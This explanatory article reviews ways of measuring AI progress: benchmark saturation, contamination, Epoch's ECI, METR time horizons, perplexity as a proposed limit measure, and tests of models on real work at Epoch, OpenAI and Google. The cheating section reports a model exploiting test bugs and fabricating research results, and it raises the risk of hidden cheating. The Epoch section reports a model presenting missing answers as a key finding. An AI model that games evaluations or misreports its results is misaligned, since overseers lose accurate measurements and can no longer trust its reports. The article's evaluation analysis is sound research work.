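# Measuring AI progress when benchmarks are disputed: token use, revenue and practitioner experience

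## What AI progress means and what a good measure of it needs

AI progress is the improvement of artificial intelligence systems over time. Researchers usually track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let anyone compare models. Many researchers doubt that the scores predict how useful a model will be in real work, and people now also measure how much text AI systems process, how much AI companies earn, how many programmers use AI and what those programmers gain from it. Each of these figures is a proxy, measured in place of something harder to observe.

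How advanced a model is depends on what "advanced" means, as two models from November 2026 illustrate. The newsletter *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The two models top the index, but when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

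### Capability, usefulness and diffusion

Capability is what a model can do when somebody uses it well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Usefulness is what the people who have the system get from it. Diffusion is the spread of existing technology to more people and more tasks. All three have been rising, which makes them easy to confuse, but any one can rise without the others.

When a laboratory trains a stronger model and keeps it in-house, only capability rises. Public models can also become more capable with little effect on the economy. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had matched industry professionals on GDPval by February 2026, but the economic effects of AI were still muted.

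A model can become more useful without changing, because a company builds better software around it or because its customers learn what to ask for. This may have happened in programming. In August 2026, the researcher Gregory Lewis suggested that earlier models might already have been good enough to change how programmers work, and that the products and habits took longer to develop.

Diffusion can increase AI use even if no model improves. Google, for example, shows AI-written summaries to people who came to search the web, so its models generate more text without anyone deciding to use AI more. Falling prices also bring in new users. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, and that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Lower prices would keep attracting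 people for a while even if all research stopped.

### Some terms

A token is a unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Providers bill by the token. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in November has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned far less over the previous twelve months. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human input.

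Speed uplift is how much faster a given set of tasks gets done because of AI, while value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total work becomes. Suppose a programmer spends ten hours of a forty-hour week on tasks that AI lets them finish in five. The speed uplift on those tasks is a factor of two, but if the five hours saved are as valuable as the other hours in the week, the value uplift is only 12.5%. Value uplift can also be the larger of the two, because AI can make possible valuable work that the programmer could never have done alone. Speed uplift leaves out such work because there is no completion time without AI to compare it with.

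### What to ask of a measure

The most basic requirement is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. For AI, this depends heavily on who chooses the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one above, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI. But Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks alone. A software company choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the one that scored lower on software.

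Even benchmarks that aim at real work involve choices like this. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) left out government and real estate because they wanted only the fields where the strongest models will matter most. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting benchmarks measure different things.

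A good measure also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, which is the hardest condition to meet. If going from 20 to 30 is a bigger improvement than going from 70 to 80, a chart of the scores won't show how fast AI is improving.

Measures can also be gamed. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The technology analyst Benedict Evans gives an early web example in *AI metrics* (2025). People talked about a site's "hits", which counted the files its server sent out. Each button on a page was an image file, so a site could get more hits from the same visitors by adding buttons. Once site owners wanted hits, the count was no longer a good guide to readership. AI developers face the same temptation with benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares a model that its developer has trained to a benchmark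 with a school student whose teachers drill them for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Figures can also mislead without any cheating, because companies can publish whichever ones flatter them. Evans notes that Apple talked about the number of apps in its store, while Google preferred cumulative activations of Android phones.

It is hard for a measure to be both timely and valid. A developer can publish benchmark scores on the day it releases a model, while revenue figures take months and any effect on national productivity takes longer still. But scoring models that quickly requires tasks a computer can grade, and these tend to be tidy, with clear answers. Epoch's alternative is to give models the messy work its staff do and have people judge the results, which is somewhat less rigorous and much less convenient.

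Finally, a measure of AI progress should separate better models from wider use. Token counts do this poorly. Evans likens them to internet bandwidth figures in 1996, which showed that something was growing. Similarly, a rise in YouTube's bandwidth could come from more viewers, more views per viewer, longer videos or sharper pictures.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis's August 2026 argument starts from the requirement that a measure have equal steps. People plot AI capability against time and infer from the shape of the line, for instance, that progress is accelerating or has stalled. Lewis argues that no available y-axis can support such conclusions.

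The reason is that there are different kinds of scale, and temperature is the standard example. "Cold, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which going from 10° to 20° is the same amount of warming as going from 20° to 30°. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. Saying how many times hotter one thing is than another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, a difference of 3.5%.

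Different claims about AI need different kinds of scale. A claim that one model is better than another needs only a scale that puts them in order. A claim that progress has sped up needs a scale with equal steps, because it compares the size of one gain with the size of another. A claim that a model is "twice as capable", or that "capability is growing exponentially", needs a scale with a true zero. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) said that Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 was a record and that it was above what an earlier trend would have predicted. The first claim would still hold if the scale were stretched in any way that kept the models in order, but the second might not.

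An invented case makes the difference plain. Four models, released six months apart, score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on some benchmark. Nobody knows how the score relates to true capability, except that a higher score means a more capable model. Here are three relationships that all satisfy that condition:

| If true capability is proportional to | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Progress is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
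| the score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | steady |
| the square of the score (divided by 100) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | speeding up |
| the square root of the score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | slowing down |

Model D ranks first in every row, but the rows differ on whether progress is speeding up. The scores alone give no reason to prefer one row over another.

Lewis breaks the problem into two steps, first from the measurement to the thing measured, and then from that to the thing people care about. Both steps work for running speed, since a person who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. The second step fails for football ability. A stopwatch gives a player's speed exactly, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but running 10% faster doesn't make someone a 10% better footballer. Benchmarks fail in the same way. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on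 a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

Could better statistics repair this? The ECI is a serious attempt. Epoch fits this equation to a large table of benchmark results:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With α set to 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. This conversion from scores to capability depends on the choice of curve. The zero point and the size of the unit are also conventions. Epoch's figure for GPT-5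 went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

Lewis concedes that using another reasonable curve would not change the broad picture much. A more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new ones to tell current models apart, but the equation assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. The ECI trend became steeper around mid-2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Designers also produced a wave of new benchmarks at that time in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. By Lewis's calculation, the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The steeper trend could therefore come from faster progress, sharper tests, or both. Epoch looked for the same steepening in three other places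 and found it in two. Lewis replies that those two may share the distortion, but admits that the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive.

Even a perfect set of benchmarks would not address the second step. If every benchmark separated models equally sharply, one unit on the scale would always mean the same change in the odds of a right answer. That would make it a real interval scale, but only for answering benchmark questions.

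Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It looks more promising because minutes have equal steps and a true zero. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes are equated with capability, this single version update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes that as a reason not to equate them. One could accept the conclusion instead, but few people who quote time horizons seem to mean that.

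The argument is strongest against inferring acceleration or slowdown from the curve of a general capability score, and much weaker against comparisons. Lewis also allows that people can often roughly rank the gaps between things, as well as the things themselves. For example, most would agree, without any unit of democracy, that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. Someone can similarly judge that one release was a larger step than another, but it is hard to see how to derive a growth rate from such judgments.

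### Measures with natural units

The best reply is to stop trying to measure capability in general and count things that have their own units, such as dollars, hours, tokens and users. These all have a true zero, and the second billion dollars is the same size as the first. Lewis largely agrees, calling economic measures perhaps the least bad summary available. What customers will pay for an upgraded model indicates what the upgrade is worth to them. For many purposes that is more important to know than how much more capable the model is, which the price may not reveal.

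Revenue is measured on a ratio scale, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of how good the models are, because twice the revenue doesn't necessarily mean models that are twice as good. A company can double its revenue by finding twice as many customers for the same model, and it can sell below cost to attract them. Where buyers all want the best model, a small lead in capability may win most of the market. Falling prices can make revenue understate progress, since customers may spend less on AI while getting more out of it.

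Thresholds further distort the relation between capability and measured progress. In an earlier round of Epoch's tests on its own work, the leading models scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues warned that this need not mean the models were 65% of the way to automation, because they may have passed the easier items first. Every one of those tasks still needed a person to find and fix the mistakes. The researchers had dropped one basic task, making a chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A slightly weaker model might have made charts nearly as good, but people would still have had to redo many of them. If so, a small gain in capability was enough to change who does the job, and a count of automated charts would rise sharply.

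## Benchmark scores and the disputes about them

AI companies publish a table of benchmark scores with almost every new model. Researchers have several complaints about these tables, and some have become more pressing as models have improved, because fewer test questions are hard for a stronger model and it is better at finding flaws in a test.

### Saturation

A benchmark can only separate models that get some questions right and others wrong. Two models that can't do any of the tasks both score 0%, even if one is much better than the other, and two that can do all of them both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that models improve so fast that they spend little time between these extremes. A benchmark is called saturated once the leading models all score near the top.

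In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 37 benchmarks without letting it write out its reasoning before answering. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated only four.

Even very hard tests can fail to show the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a collection of difficult software tasks. In June 2026, it gave 38 of the hardest to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR would have had to write more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

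A benchmark can still be useful after its scores become imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The model's horizon could therefore have been barely longer than that of Opus 4.5, which was about five hours, or thirteen times as long. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that progress had been faster than expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best model at the end of the year had been 24 hours.

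Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough to be informative. For example, METR reported in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

### Leaked test material

AI models learn from text collected across the internet, which can include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score reflects memory as well as ability, and outsiders who can't inspect the training data have trouble telling the two apart.

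In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Using public projects makes the tasks realistic, but it also means the fixes were already on the web. Private tests avoid this problem, though outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

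A score can also be too high even when no test data has leaked. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it in general.

### Tasks that a computer can score

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work because automatic grading favours tidy tasks.

Passing an automatic test is also a lower standard than doing the job. A program can check, for example, whether a bug fix makes the software behave correctly, but not whether the new code is readable or suits the rest of the project. METR asked people who maintain software projects to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and they would have rejected about half.

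The way developers train models makes this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions. The method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The easiest tasks to grade are therefore also the easiest to train on, so an average over benchmarks would overstate general progress even if no test had leaked. Naam thinks the overstatement is very large, because horizons estimated from benchmarks are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own work.

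### How much computation a model may spend

Many models do better if they can work on a problem for longer, make several attempts or divide the work among copies of themselves. All of this costs money, so a score depends partly on the tester's budget.

R&D World reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in June 2026, scored 88.8 on one of the launch benchmarks when working as a single model, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 88.0. In its "ultra mode", which hands parts of the work to subagents, it scored 91.9. Changing the mode added 3.1 points, almost four times the gap between the two models. If a table listed one company's ultra mode beside another company's ordinary mode, the difference in scores would reflect budgets as well as models.

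The right score depends on what it will be used for. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do at its best, for instance to judge whether it is dangerous, needs a score from tests run with a large budget. A customer who will run the model thousands of times a day needs the score at the price they will pay. Developers could serve both by publishing scores at several levels of spending.

### Cheating

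METR uses "cheating" for cases where a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World noted that OpenAI also acknowledged in its own documentation that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

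METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts, and the answer determined the result:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

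The figures differ so much because long tasks largely determine where a strong model's success rate drops to 50%. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the ways of handling cheating is satisfactory. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did what the task asked, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill that the task wasn't meant to test. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when explaining the result, and someone who saw only the standard figure would have done the same.

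METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The judgment is reasonable, but METR was using the trend to interpret a measurement that would normally help to test it.

The standard method also works only for cheating that testers notice. If a later model hid its cheating better, its measured horizon would go up. METR adds that the rate of cheating can depend on the exact wording of the instructions, so two testers acting in good faith could get different results for the same model.

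### How ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale

Combining benchmarks of different difficulty is one way around saturation, because some always fall in the informative range. Epoch AI's ECI does this with the method that Ho and colleagues developed with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. The scores are hard to combine because no model has been run on every test. Models from 2023 have no scores on many tests from 2026, and nobody runs the newest models on the easiest old ones.

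The solution is to estimate model abilities and benchmark difficulties together. Chess ratings work similarly. Two players who have never met can be compared by rating because they have played some of the same opponents, or opponents of those opponents.

Take an invented case with two benchmarks, called Easy and Hard, and three models. The Old model has taken only Easy and the New one only Hard, but the Middle model has taken both:

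| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 50% | none |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | none | 50% |

On ECI's S-shaped curve, with the steepness set to 1, the Middle model's capability is two units above Easy's difficulty and one unit below Hard's, so Hard is three units more difficult than Easy. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Old scores 50% on Easy and New scores 50% on Hard, so New is three units more capable than Old, although the two models have no test in common.

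The real calculation covers around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and it also estimates the steepness of each benchmark's curve. No set of values reproduces every score exactly, so a computer looks for the set that comes closest overall.

The example also shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose the developer of the Middle model had drilled it on problems like those in Hard, and it had scored 50% there too. Hard would then appear only two units more difficult than Easy, and the estimated gap between Old and New would shrink from three units to two, though neither model had changed. With hundreds of scores, errors like this partly cancel out, unless most developers optimise for the same few benchmarks.

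Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model with a single number oversimplifies it. Their method also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it uses. Still, the ranking it produces matches what they would expect from using the models. They also used the long record to estimate that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach a given level of capability. When they simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, they could reliably detect it within two to three months, though in practice sharper new tests might be mistaken for such a change.

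### How METR measures a time horizon

Unlike ECI, METR's time horizon is measured in familiar units of time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the method in detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR starts by timing people on its test, which currently has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Each task has a program that checks whether a solution is correct. Professional software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in 20, 30 and 45 minutes and a fourth fails, the human time for the task is 30 minutes, the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable timings and used an expert's figure instead.

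Next, an AI model attempts the same tasks, several times each. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes. It then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the human time in minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number a reflects how good the model is, and b how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

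Suppose that the best fit for some model has a = 6 and b = 1. The curve then gives these probabilities:

| Human time | log₂(t) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −2 | 12% |

The 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes, which is 64 minutes here. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes, which is a better guide for anyone who needs a fairly reliable model.

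A horizon of 64 minutes describes the model's performance on these kinds of task, at a success rate that few employers would accept. It doesn't mean that the model works for 64 minutes, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

The 80% horizon can also fall when a model improves on hard tasks, as METR acknowledges in its January 2026 note on the limits of the measure. The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model is better at very long tasks and the same at short ones, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the estimated success rate on short tasks.

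METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to get a trend. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and Opus 4.6's was about 180 times as long. METR has the least data on the longest tasks, where it now matters most. Its January 2026 update enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

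### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It put the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. The earlier chart had given a doubling time of about four months.

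Results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its staff's job, and staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models also improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the best recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than what METR's staff would find useful, or the two findings would conflict. Ratings like these rank models but don't measure how fast they are improving, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

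Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised the field's evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The update supports the critics' main complaint, that success on tasks a computer can grade poorly predicts success on other work. But it also weakens the suggestion that models are improving only on such tasks, since their evaluation designs got better within a year.

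### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve and let the results determine its shape.

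The relationship between how long tasks took people and how hard they were for AI was close to a straight line over most task lengths, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that took people ten times as long was hardly any harder for AI. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

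The flat stretch can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model succeeds at 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of thirty-minute tasks, and its success rate crosses 50% at around 8 minutes. If its successor does two percentage points better on everything, it succeeds at exactly 50% of the thirty-minute tasks, so its horizon is 30 minutes. The horizon has almost quadrupled because of an improvement that hardly any user would notice.

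Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and their estimates were more accurate than a straight-line fit like METR's on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the finding changes estimates of past AI progress more than the latest figures.

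They also estimated each model's underlying ability at the tasks without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at this kind of software task, even where its figures are poor estimates of time. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may bend again for longer tasks, which nobody can check until those tasks exist.

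The standard calculation treats each human completion time as exact, although it may come from two or three people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried this uncertainty through to the final results.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others, by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then correspond to a true horizon of about 5 to 28 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail a task would have needed longer than those who succeed.

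The trend holds because an error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have used stronger engineers for harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test with the public data. If METR did, an average engineer would take longer on those tasks than the recorded times suggest, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

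A stable past trend also doesn't determine the future one. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Someone who extends METR's line by two years is assuming a shape of progress that the data cannot confirm.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

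Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and needs no test questions, entered the debate in late 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, had proposed on 30 November that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement needs a measure of ability, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

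A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model that gave equal probability to four options each time would have the same perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

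Perplexity avoids several of the problems with benchmarks. Nobody has to write questions or grade answers, and the model has no task environment to exploit. Perplexity also changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a score on a hard test can stay at zero for years and then rise suddenly. Contamination is still a danger, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it very well. Testers would need fresh text and would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

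Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

This last objection is the most serious for a limit on capability. Developers first train a model to predict text and later use reinforcement learning to make it better at finishing tasks. The later training can improve a model greatly without improving its predictions. Under a limit on perplexity, a laboratory could therefore shift its effort from prediction to reinforcement learning and make its models more capable without changing the official figure.

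The proposed limit might also give companies a reason to make their models look worse, when they normally want them to score well. A developer can make a model predict text badly without making it bad at its work. Perplexity is probably more useful to researchers comparing similar models inside one laboratory, where nobody gains from distorting it.

### The case for benchmarks

The main defence of benchmarks is that they are easy to rerun. Writing the tasks and timing people on them takes a lot of work, but a tester does most of it once and can then test each new model with far less effort. ECI takes even less work because it uses existing scores, so it needs no new tests and no users to vote on answers.

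Benchmarks also allow direct comparisons. A tester can give two models the same tasks on the same day, with the same instructions and budget. If one does much better, better advertising or more customers can't be the reason. Testers can also compare new models with ones from years earlier, as long as the older models are still available. When METR enlarged its test in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

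METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the raw data and the analysis code, so outsiders can check the results. People with no connection to METR have used this material to find the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes and to estimate the effect of badly timed human attempts. Companies rarely publish enough about their finances or their internal use of AI for outsiders to check those figures in the same way.

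Many of the faults described above also matter less when the question is narrow. Someone choosing between two models for a programming project can run both on a recent software benchmark, check a sample of the attempts for cheating, and learn something useful in an afternoon. The same scores are much weaker evidence about how soon AI will be able to do a programmer's whole job.

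## Tests on real work inside organisations

A more direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to give it work that an organisation's staff already do and judge the result as if it were a colleague's. People do the grading, so the tasks can be as vague and untidy as they normally are. Epoch AI has run tests like this on its own work, and OpenAI and Google have published figures on how AI agents handle tasks inside the companies. At all three, the models do much worse than their benchmark results suggest, though it is hard to say by how much.

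### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of the tasks in his job to AI. The models failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October, Hong and colleagues expanded the idea into a larger collection, the Epoch Automation Reports.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and it tried each task once without human help. Its score was the percentage of items it met on a checklist of what Epoch expects from its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task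 to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%.

In November, Hong tested six models, including the successors of those two. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. The models came closest to the standard in data centre analysis, where two Claude models worked at the level of a contractor.

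Between the two rounds, Fable's ECI score rose from 166 in late October to 174 for the new version, and the score of OpenAI's model rose from 169 to about the same level. If the rounds are comparable, both companies' models improved clearly on benchmarks in a few weeks, but only Anthropic's also did better on Epoch's work.

Some of the failures were matters of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Other failures would count as failures in any organisation. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

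The November models had similar trouble with research. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could be hard to get around, because a model that can't recognise that its draft is worse than a colleague's may not revise it. It also makes models poor graders for this kind of test, so Epoch can't cheaply run the test on hundreds of tasks.

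Eleven tasks is a very small sample. Two tasks could produce a 17-point gap in the average if one model did almost everything right on them and the other almost nothing. With one attempt per task, luck also affects the scores. The graders know Epoch's house style, and another organisation might have been happy with the cluttered chart.

The ranking changes with the choice of work. Kan and colleagues wrote the 206 tasks in GDPx with help from 14 specialised partners, covering fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although it is weak at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence of which model Epoch should use, but weak evidence of which is better at work in general.

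The finding that no model passed is more reliable, because bad luck on one or two tasks could not explain it. But the pass mark is high. Colleagues often send back a person's first draft too, so it would help to know how Epoch's own employees score on a first attempt without feedback.

### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how much coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. It covered tasks that OpenAI's own staff had assigned. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

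Google's comparable figures are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes how it built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the card to 13 October.

Records like these have an advantage over Epoch's test because staff assigned the tasks to get work done, not to create an exam. The drawback is that staff decide what to give the agents. Someone who has learned that agents are bad at inference code may hand over only the easy parts, which raises the success rate, or only the problems they are stuck on, which lowers it.

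### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses the two companies' figures to argue that forecasts built on benchmarks are badly wrong. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success, and estimates the benchmark-based ones by converting models' ECI scores into the horizons expected on METR's tests. The comparison also includes *AI 2027*, a scenario that projected very rapid progress.

| Horizon based on benchmarks or forecasts | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
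| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted from the ECI score of the matching model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Predicted for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

From the last row, the internal horizons work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and about 9 minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). If the first row uses the same internal figures, the horizons predicted from benchmarks were between six and seven hours for the models concerned.

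The first row is the fairest comparison because it sets what a model should be able to do, judging by its benchmark scores, against what that model did at work. The middle row tests a forecast, which can be wrong even if the benchmarks are sound. The last row compares one company's agents with the best models anywhere, which makes the gap about four times as large.

The two companies have different models, staff and code, yet both horizons are around ten minutes, which counts in Naam's favour. But Naam describes Google as starting to follow OpenAI's example in what it publishes, so the two figures may share the same faults.

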